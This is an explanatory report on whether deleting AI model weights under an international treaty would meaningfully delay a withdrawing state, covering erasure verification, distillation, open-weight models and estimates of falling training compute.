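# Deleting AI model weights when retraining keeps getting cheaper

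## What deleting a model is meant to achieve

Deleting an AI model means destroying every copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An international agreement could require its members to delete models that they jointly consider too dangerous, so that a state that later leaves the agreement cannot simply switch them back on. No such agreement is in force, but proposals for limiting AI by treaty have become quite detailed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. How much deletion contributes to such a treaty depends on how hard it is to make the model again.

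### Weights and the training run

The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the binary*, describes weights as the basic numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. A modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from more or less random values. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Later rounds, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant or a programming agent.

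Engineers understand the training procedure well, but as Scher and colleagues stress, the inner workings of the finished model are largely opaque to them, and no one can set the weights by hand to obtain a chosen behaviour. There is no design from which to rebuild a model, so someone who has lost the weights and can find no other copy must repeat the training.

Training compute, the usual measure of a training run's size, is the total number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released later that year. Neither was among the largest runs of its time.

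The resulting file is small. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, and copying them over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours.

A rough calculation shows how much more hardware it takes to train a model than to run one. The H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold a one-terabyte model and run it for a modest number of users. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps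 40% of that, so sixteen would need 4 × 10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 20 years. Finishing in two months would take some 2,000 chips, which would cost over $60 million at the same price per chip. The owner would also need a building, electricity, data and people who know how to train a model.

Sixteen H100s are also the largest cluster that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. A state or company that kept a one-terabyte model file could therefore run it on hardware that no inspector monitors, whereas training a replacement would take enough chips to attract attention. Deletion is meant to force a state that withdraws from the treaty to train a new model instead of running a saved one.

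### Why an agreement would want it done early

Arms control treaties normally let their members leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed a range of agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that lists criteria for the whole treaty to lapse. They mainly regulate how a single dissatisfied state can leave. Finke expects governments to want this option especially for AI, because their view of its risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. The draft by Scher and colleagues accordingly lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. They add that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build in practice, as North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

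When a state withdraws from a treaty, its promise not to run a model lapses on the day the withdrawal takes effect. If the state had only locked the weights in a vault, it could be running the model that evening. Deletion still has an effect after withdrawal, because a government that regrets the treaty, which may well be a successor to the one that signed it, has to train the model again.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) reached the same conclusion about nuclear disarmament in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the verification institute VERTIC. They imagine a state that gives up all its nuclear weapons and decides one year later, perhaps under new leadership, to rebuild them. If the state had left its stocks of weapons-usable material and its production plants for last, a year would probably have been too short to eliminate them, and most of what it needed would still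 be in place. If it had eliminated them while reducing its arsenal, it would have far less to restart from. They conclude that such steps are best taken as soon as possible, even before disarmament is complete.

Judged by this advice, deletion looks very attractive. Erasing files takes hours or days, while dismantling an industrial plant takes years, so a treaty could schedule deletion for its opening weeks, when political commitment is presumably highest. The deletion itself also doesn't depend on anyone's continued goodwill, although *The Closing Window* calls proving that no copy remains an unsolved problem.

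Another benefit is predictability, which Cliff and colleagues consider arguably the most important one. If states can estimate how long it would take to rebuild a destroyed capability, they can plan around that estimate. In *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) describe how a state that doubts it would notice a rival's cheating in time has an incentive to keep a capability in reserve, which makes the arrangement easier to reverse. With AI models, the obvious reserve is a hidden copy of the weights. A government has less reason to keep one if it can count on, say, ten months of warning before a rival can finish rebuilding its model.

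Some people want disarmament to stay partly reversible. Cliff and colleagues recount the writer Jonathan Schell's argument that the shared ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would itself deter states from rearming, since others could quickly follow. States may also be more willing to give something up if they know they could get it back. The US National Academy of Sciences objected that letting states keep the ability to rebuild makes cheating easier and harder to detect, and could set off a rush to rearm in a crisis. In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) call this tension the "irreversibility paradox", a term they take from Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams. A withdrawal clause, for example, makes every step under a treaty less final, but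 fewer states will join without one.

Deletion is arguably a compromise between these positions. A state may be more willing to delete a model than to give up such models permanently, because it knows it could pay to train another. But the compromise works only if the cost and delay of retraining are large enough to matter, and if all parties roughly agree on how large they are.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

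The NPT Review Conference of 2000 adopted a "principle of irreversibility" for nuclear disarmament, and diplomats have invoked it ever since without agreeing on what it means. Cliff and colleagues propose ranking disarmament steps by how costly and difficult they would be to reverse. They reject the dictionary sense of irreversible, which is impossible to undo, because people will still know how to build a bomb after the last one is gone, and a determined state can always start again. The measures taken to disable North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, one of their cases, rank low on this scale because they would have delayed a restart by only around a year.

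Later work refined the scale. The University of York, which hosted a research project on the subject from 2022 to 2024, describes irreversibility in terms of the time, cost and difficulty of rearmament. The most usable criterion comes from Muti and colleagues, who consider one disarmament activity more irreversible than another if rebuilding what it removed takes more time and more resources. A 2018 paper by an international partnership on disarmament verification, summarised by Mayhew and colleagues, also counts how likely others are to detect the attempt. Early detection matters because it gives other states a chance to respond before the attempt succeeds. Taken together, these criteria make a step more irreversible the more time, money and visible effort it takes to reverse.

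So no deletion is completely irreversible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) distinguishes "total" irreversibility, which no process can guarantee, from "adequate" irreversibility, which negotiators can aim for. For AI models, a mere promise not to run a model is the easiest step to reverse. Storing the weights under international seal is only slightly harder to reverse, because a state that breaks the seal has its model back at once. Deletion is harder to reverse than either, and how much harder depends on what else the state gives up.

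The literature on nuclear disarmament helps to judge this. Ritchie separates a state's capacity to reverse a decision from its intent to do so, and deletion affects only capacity. He also treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, shared meanings and institutions, which breaks down only when the links between them loosen. By that standard, a laboratory that has erased a model but kept its chips and engineers remains largely intact. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) makes a related distinction between removing existing capabilities and removing the capacity to produce new ones. Deletion does only the first. Muti and colleagues argue that a programme of measures should be judged as a whole. Several measures that are each fairly easy to reverse can together form a serious obstacle, and the more of them a state has to undo, the more likely someone is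 to notice early.

The nuclear literature generally expects reversal to get harder with time, as weapons specialists retire without successors. Mayhew and colleagues report Ritchie's argument that the longer states go without nuclear testing, the harder it becomes to resume. For a deleted model, there is a strong force in the opposite direction, because better algorithms and data steadily reduce the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues expect that some of this progress may be impossible to stop even under their own draft, which bans much of the relevant research. A deletion may therefore be hard to reverse when it happens but much easier to reverse a few years later, so any statement about its irreversibility should specify a date.

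### The equivalent model and the question to answer

A withdrawing state needs only an equivalent model, not the exact weights it destroyed. An equivalent model is a newly trained one that matches the deleted model on the capabilities the agreement covers. Two training runs that start from different random values end with different weights, even on the same data, but can still produce models of much the same ability.

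Two features of this definition make the state's task easier. First, the new model has to match the original only on a list of capabilities. If the parties deleted a model because it could break into well-defended computer networks without human help, a new model that can do this is equivalent for their purposes, even if it is worse at other tasks, and it may take less compute to train than the original did. Second, the standard is fixed at the date of deletion, so a state that withdraws after five years only has to match a five-year-old model, even if other developers have built better ones since.

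The state's retraining cost is what it must then spend, in money, chips and time, to obtain the equivalent model. Its reconstitution time runs from the decision to rebuild until the capability is usable again, including the time for acquiring chips, preparing data, training and testing. The two don't always change in proportion. If the required compute halves, a given cluster finishes the run in half the time, but collecting the data and testing the result may take as long as before. Both also differ greatly between states. Finke cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far and twelve months for the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. A state that has kept a suitable data centre avoids that wait, so the same deletion can delay it far less than it delays a state that must build one.

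Suppose that inspectors verify on day one that a state has deleted its model, and that the state withdraws one, three or five years later and sets out to train an equivalent. How much time and money would it need in each case? An estimate for day one alone would overstate the protection, because the state is unlikely to withdraw right after signing. The time matters chiefly in comparison with how long other states need to notice the attempt and respond.

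To answer this question, an analyst first lists what the state still has after the deletion, including its chips, data, staff and any models that others have published. The analyst then estimates how fast the training compute needed for an equivalent model falls, and how fast the prices of compute and other inputs change. These rates can be used to calculate the retraining cost at a later date and, given the state's stock of chips, the reconstitution time. A comparison with fissile material, the standard case of a step that is hard to reverse, shows how much of the disarmament reasoning applies to deleting model weights. The analyst can then ask which treaty terms would slow the decline in the retraining cost and the reconstitution time.

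## What the deletion removes and what survives it

The case for deleting weights assumes that every copy is gone. No state can yet prove this to another, even if it has erased everything. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, explains that training a frontier model already produces many copies. Developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous checkpoints, or snapshots, along the way. He argues that even a tamper-proof log of the whole run would not prove that no other copies exist, since someone could still extract weights from the hardware, and the developer could do so far more easily than an outsider.

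### What a proof of erasure can show

Computer scientists can prove that one particular device no longer holds a file. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof of secure erasure as an exchange in which a verifier seeks evidence that a device has erased its memory before the exchange ends. In most methods, the verifier sends random data as large as the device's entire writable memory, and the device has to store it and send it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it correctly had no room left for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) states the formal condition that, at some step of every successful exchange, the device's memory must hold exactly the verifier's data, which must be as large as the writable memory.

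*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several of these methods and finds that one erases only a small fraction of the memory, another lacks a security proof, and a third combines full erasure with a formal proof. Even a flawless method covers only the device being tested. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the test is worthless if a second machine can compute the answers, so most designs assume that the device is cut off from the outside. Their own designs require only that the device's connection to any outside machine be relatively slow.

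For a treaty, the second machine is a problem even if it takes no part in the test, because it may hold a copy of the same weights. Inspectors would have to account for every storage device that could ever have received the file, including those they don't know about. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues count among the field's main difficulties that a negative claim carries a heavier burden of proof than a positive one. They build their own proposals around chips, because states can place verifiable controls on a physical asset more easily than on algorithms or data, which includes model weights.

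Proving that a copy still exists is much easier than proving deletion. The holder registers a fingerprint of the file, a short value computed from its contents. Later the verifier sends unpredictable challenges, and the holder answers each with a short proof that it could not compute without the file. The verifier never sees the weights, but an auditor must first check that the registered file is the model. Established cryptographic tools are sufficient for this. Treaty inspectors could use them to verify that a state has kept a sealed copy, but could not use this method to rule out other copies.

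Evidence that is less technical can raise confidence in a deletion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. They also suggest securing the weights so that they never leave a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in 2026, says that monitoring every copy of a model is difficult but perhaps feasible if developers can protect the weights from theft in a small number of data centres. Confidence in a deletion would then depend largely on how the developer handled the model before anyone thought of deleting it. It would be much higher for a model that never left one guarded building than for one that has served customers from dozens of sites.

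Barnett, who is more pessimistic, argues that surveillance that begins after training may come too late, and that governments should therefore at least monitor which models the developer runs, as if a copy had survived. His institute would prefer that nobody trained such models, and the difficulty of deletion supports its case. Harack and colleagues are considerably more hopeful about AI treaties, but they rely on monitoring computation in data centres, which does little to help inspectors find a stray copy of the weights.

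If a copy of the weights survives, the cost of retraining is irrelevant, so what follows assumes that no copy does. An analyst who doubts this would need to shorten any estimated delay accordingly.

### What the laboratory still has

After every copy of a model's weights is deleted, the laboratory still has its chips, training data, code, notes and staff. Customers and colleagues have saved things the model wrote, and other developers' published models can be downloaded. All of these lower the cost of retraining, but in different ways.

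Having chips already mainly saves the state time, because it doesn't have to acquire them first. MIRI notes that most chips that can run AI models can also train them, so if the state has been using 2,000 H100s to run permitted models, it can switch them to a two-month training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Chips are also the only item on the list that inspectors can count, which is why treaty drafts limit them separately.

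The training data may be more valuable than it appears. In a 2026 essay on progress in AI software, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes how developers have moved from uncurated web text to heavily processed and often synthetic material, aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error. A state that keeps the finished dataset avoids the expense and delay of assembling it again, and extra chips would only partly shorten that delay. The dataset is larger than the weights but still manageable. Ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), at about four bytes each, take up about 40 terabytes. Any treaty that ordered the dataset's destruction would face the same problem of undetected copies.

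The code and the recipe let the laboratory run the same training again. The recipe includes the model's architecture, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the size of the adjustment at each step. With the code, the recipe and the chips, engineers can start a new run within weeks. Records of failed experiments also help the staff avoid approaches that didn't work. If a treaty required the laboratory to destroy its notes as well, the engineers would still remember a good deal.

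The engineers and everyone else would also remember that the model had worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, since developers invest far more in copying a result once they know it has been achieved. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some of them using several times less training compute. These teams had never had the original models, so a laboratory that built the deleted model would start from a much better position.

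### Research that need not be repeated

The value of the surviving recipe depends on how developers divide their computing budgets between research and the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this division for three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the paper takes total research and development (R&D) spending on compute from their stock market listing documents. It estimates the cost of the final runs from the FLOP each released model required, the chips' probable efficiency, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For OpenAI, it uses press reports of total spending and Epoch AI's estimates of the training runs behind the models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, excluding the preceding trial runs.

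| Company and period | R&D spending on compute | Share for final runs | Final runs, in dollars (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A laboratory that keeps the results of this work needs to repeat only the final run. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on compute to develop a model, including $100 million on the final run. If it deletes only the weights, it can train an equivalent model for about $100 million at unchanged prices, because it still has what it learned from the other $900 million of work.

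By the same reasoning, destroying the research records along with the weights could raise the retraining cost by a factor of at most about four to ten on these figures. The true factor is probably well below that, because some of the research served later models or came to nothing, and nobody would repeat all of it. Developers can also learn from other companies. If they learn a great deal this way, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, since leading companies have already done the exploring. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

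Their shares are also quite uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. The shares are also measured in dollars, and the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Final runs still took the smaller part of the money at all three companies. A state that built the deleted model itself can therefore estimate its retraining cost by starting with the cost of the final run and adding the cost of replacing any data it has lost.

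### Distillation

Repeating the final run takes the most compute of any way to use what survives. Distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), can take much less. When a model learns from raw text, each example shows only which word came next. A teacher's output contains more information because it assigns a probability to every word the teacher knows. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the phrase "the beginning of a beautiful ___". The teacher, Google's language model BERT, assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life", and some probability to "future", "story" and "world". A student trained on these probabilities learns from one sentence what it would otherwise have to infer from many.

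The teacher processes a passage and produces a raw score zᵢ for each possible next word i. The software converts these scores into probabilities tᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is called the temperature. Setting T above 1 raises small probabilities relative to large ones. The student then makes its prediction sᵢ for the same passage at the same temperature. The software computes the loss −Σᵢ tᵢ log sᵢ, which is smallest when the two distributions agree, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. It repeats these steps over the whole training text.

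DistilBERT, the student, had 40% fewer parameters than BERT and retained 97% of its performance, scoring 77.0 against 79.5 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Training took eight graphics processors about 90 hours, or 720 processor-hours. Epoch AI describes this as 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but the DistilBERT paper compares it with RoBERTa, a later model that needed 1,024 processors for a day, or 24,576 processor-hours. Since 720 is about 3% of 24,576, the figure is not a measured saving over BERT, though it does show that DistilBERT took little compute to train by the standards of the time.

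DistilBERT also had help that a deletion would take away. Sanh and colleagues initialized the student with every second layer of the teacher, and trained it to match the teacher's internal states as well as its predictions. When they started from random weights, the GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, from 97% of BERT's performance to about 92%. Training without matching the internal states lowered the score by 1.5 points. Someone who has only saved text from a deleted model can use neither aid, and usually doesn't have the model's full output probabilities either.

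Even so, text alone can pass on much of a model's ability. Developers typically send a strong model many questions, save its answers and train a smaller model to reproduce them. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME and MATH, which cover competition mathematics, and on GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

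| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Without a teacher, a model would have needed several times more pre-training compute to reach such scores on GPQA and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. This gap suggests that the savings from distillation depend heavily on the test. Evidence across broader sets of tasks points to smaller gains. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound because the developers had also changed other things. When people compared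 answers from GPT-5 and its smaller relative GPT-5-mini, only about 56% preferred GPT-5. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, probably less than ten, and by much more if only a few narrow abilities matter.

A treaty that covers only certain capabilities concerns the narrow case, so a state may come closer to the larger savings. But distilled models tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and developers may have tuned them to particular tests. Distillation also doesn't replace the large-scale trial-and-error training that models need to reason well in many different settings. If the dangerous capability is, say, breaking into defended networks over many steps, a state would probably still have to build the practice environments and do that training itself.

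Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and at four bytes each they take up 16 gigabytes, far less than the weights. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude, which Epoch AI estimates may have yielded 100 billion tokens. A widely used model leaves its answers on customers' computers in many countries, and no inspector can collect them all. A model that its developer never released leaves far fewer answers, which is another reason to delete a model early, before it has had many users.

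### Open-weight models as a ceiling

The best surviving teacher may well be an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Thousands of people may hold copies of such models, so no treaty can recall them. At most, a deletion withholds what the deleted model could do that the best open-weight model can't. If the two are equally capable, even a verified deletion withholds nothing.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the overall leader by only four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day, it looked for the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by an average of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An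 earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 put the lag at three months, so it may have grown slightly.

Four months is a low estimate of the lag. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. If its estimated score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot tune them for. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and correcting for this would raise four months to seven or eight. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and the index omits any model without enough public results. A government that deletes an unreleased model may therefore be withholding capabilities further ahead of open-weight models than the index suggests.

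A time lag is also a poor measure of how far apart the models are at a given moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another composite index and found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If the capability that worries governments appears only near the top of the scale, GLM-5.2 may still lack it.

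A treaty's effect depends on whether developers keep publishing models. If they do, other developers' releases will catch up with the deleted models within roughly four to eight months, and no state will need to retrain anything. Ordinary people may have the same ability at home within about a year, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. If the treaty also stops new releases, published models will remain behind the deleted ones, but every state can start from what is already published. It can use an open-weight model as a teacher, or continue training it on selected data, which takes far less compute than starting from random weights. The state then pays only for the training needed to close the remaining gap.

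An analyst should therefore test the best open-weight models on the capabilities in question before assigning any value to a deletion. A general index can overstate or understate the gap in a particular capability, since an open-weight model that trails by four months overall may be level in programming and a year behind in biology.

### Whether skill fades

Everything described so far that survives deletion makes retraining cheaper, but one argument about nuclear weapons suggests that stopping work on a technology can make it harder to rebuild. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers to argue that building a bomb requires knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They argued that if design work stopped and the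 designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would become uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A later government could start again, but it would be reinventing the bomb more than copying it. An article about their work in The Independent explained that even experienced laboratory scientists sometimes need personal instruction or long trial and error to make a procedure work.

The same could happen to a laboratory that has deleted its model. If its engineers retire or move to other fields and nobody maintains the software, a new team might find five years later that the old recipe doesn't run. This would raise the cost of retraining over time and cancel out at least part of the fall from better algorithms and data. Ritchie includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the processes that make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse, and it should be considered here too.

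Some evidence suggests that such skill matters in AI. MiniMax and Z.ai could read the published research and study their competitors' models, yet both still spent far more on experiments than on final training runs. Companies also pay highly for experience. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek even after adjusting for purchasing power. *The Closing Window* describes the group of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as relatively small, and these researchers presumably know things that are not in the code.

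But far more of the knowledge needed to train a model is written down than in weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and pass on impersonally, for instance as computer files. Training code fits this definition. A machinist still needs skill to make a weapon component from a drawing, whereas a computer carries out a training program as written. Much of this code is public, and developers of open models often publish detailed accounts of how they trained them. A state trying to reach a standard that is five years old needs competent engineers who can follow such accounts, not the few people who could advance the state of the art.

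AI models can increasingly supply the engineering as well. Among the people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the share of working days on which they merged code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later, according to a study listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in July 2026. This evidence covers one product at one company, and writing such code isn't the same as keeping a large training run stable, but it suggests that one experienced engineer with a good model can replace part of a team. A treaty might also require deleting the strongest programming models, but the open-weight ones would remain. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, to be capable of many of the programming and agentic tasks (those a model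 carries out over many steps on its own) behind Anthropic's commercial success.

Timing weakens the nuclear argument further. MacKenzie and Spinardi were concerned with the loss of a whole generation of designers, which takes decades, whereas a state might withdraw from an AI treaty after one, three or five years. Most of the engineers will still be working then, and if the treaty permits smaller models, many will be training them every day. Their skills would fade faster under a ban on all such work, but even then, AlphaFold 2 and the early reasoning models suggest that capable newcomers need months to learn what they lack. An analyst could reasonably add a few months to the reconstitution time of a state whose teams have dispersed, but has little reason to add any for a state that has kept its laboratory together.

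## How fast the required training compute falls

A laboratory that has kept its training recipe can repeat the original run, but it will rarely need that much compute, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls each year. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train this year, matching it next year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a factor of 3 and 5 × 10²³ at a factor of 20. Published estimates span more than this range, so few assumptions affect the value of a deletion as much as the choice of factor.

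Progress at the frontier is also studied, meaning how much the best models would improve each year if nobody used more compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, distinguishes it from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is hard to observe because it depends on how an old design would have performed if someone had trained it with far more compute than anyone did. To measure catch-up progress, an analyst needs only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Catch-up progress may also be faster, since followers know that the goal is attainable and can train on text generated by the leading model. A state that retrains a deleted model is always catching up, so the relevant forecast is of catch-up progress, not frontier progress.

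### Two ways to measure the decline

In the more direct method, the analyst picks a capability level, such as 20 points on a benchmark index, and lists in order of release the models that reached it. The analyst keeps only the models that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list, plots the logarithm (base 10) of their compute against their release dates, and fits a straight line. If the line falls by s per year, the required compute falls by a factor of 10ˢ per year.

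Scher estimated how fast the required training compute fell for models released between 2023 and 2025. He took the compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index, which gave him twelve slopes. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude per year, or a factor of 16. The mean, weighted toward the levels he trusted more, was 1.76, or a factor of nearly 60. Also taking earlier studies into account, he forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. On Scher's central forecast, a developer could match its score a year later with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

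Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model instead. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within a family, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. Once they had k, they could calculate b for every other model and see how quickly it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, then ln F can fall by Δb/k without any loss of capability, so the required compute falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, this gives a factor of about 6.

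That figure follows the most capable models at each date. For the most compute-efficient models (those with the highest b), Ho and colleagues found a factor of about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. A state that wants to retrain with little compute would presumably copy the most efficient training method available, so the second figure may be more relevant to it.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an older statistical study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, is the source of the often-quoted factor of 3 per year. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and deals only with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It predates reasoning models and most of today's post-training, so it is best read as history. In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led both statistical studies, gave a best guess of a factor of 10 when all training compute is counted,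 with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He warned that this guess could change from one day to the next.

Gundlach made a much narrower measurement in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, using records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. The data are fixed and the model is limited to about 124 million active parameters, so contestants can improve little besides the model's design and training procedure. Gundlach combined these records with what he could establish about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and found that the required compute had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 per year up to 2026.

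| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Models of 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, with k from three Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, median slope | Models of 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
| MIRI, weighted mean | The same slopes | about 60 | |
| MIRI, forecast | Scher's judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
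| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | His judgement in 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach | Speedrun, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from comparing very few models. Scher's line for 45 points starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The fitted line therefore falls by a factor of 30,000 per year, though the gap between the two models did not come from a discovery made that week. Without Grok 3, the line still falls by a factor of more than 3,000 per year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, a month after Grok 4's release. If compute kept falling at that rate for twelve months, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

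The lines that cover more time look more believable. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 20 points, and the line for that level runs through eight models over 28 months, from March 2023 to July 2025. It shows the required compute falling by a factor of 8.6 per year. The lines for 30 to 45 points all cover less than nine months. Scher's median counts a slope measured over half a year the same as one measured over two years, and his weights depend on his own judgement. The line for 20 points is arguably the best evidence in his data, though it covers only one capability level.

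Ho and colleagues used even fewer models for the decisive step, estimating k from three families of four models each. The Llama 1 and Llama 2 families imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. They couldn't explain the difference and were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to drop it.

Most leading companies don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Errors in these estimates matter a great deal when analysts fit a trend line to the models that used the least compute, because a model whose compute is underestimated will look like a breakthrough. In an early version of Scher's analysis, a few faulty entries pushed the result to around 200. Missing data can also bias the result downwards, because efficient models with unknown compute are left off the graph.

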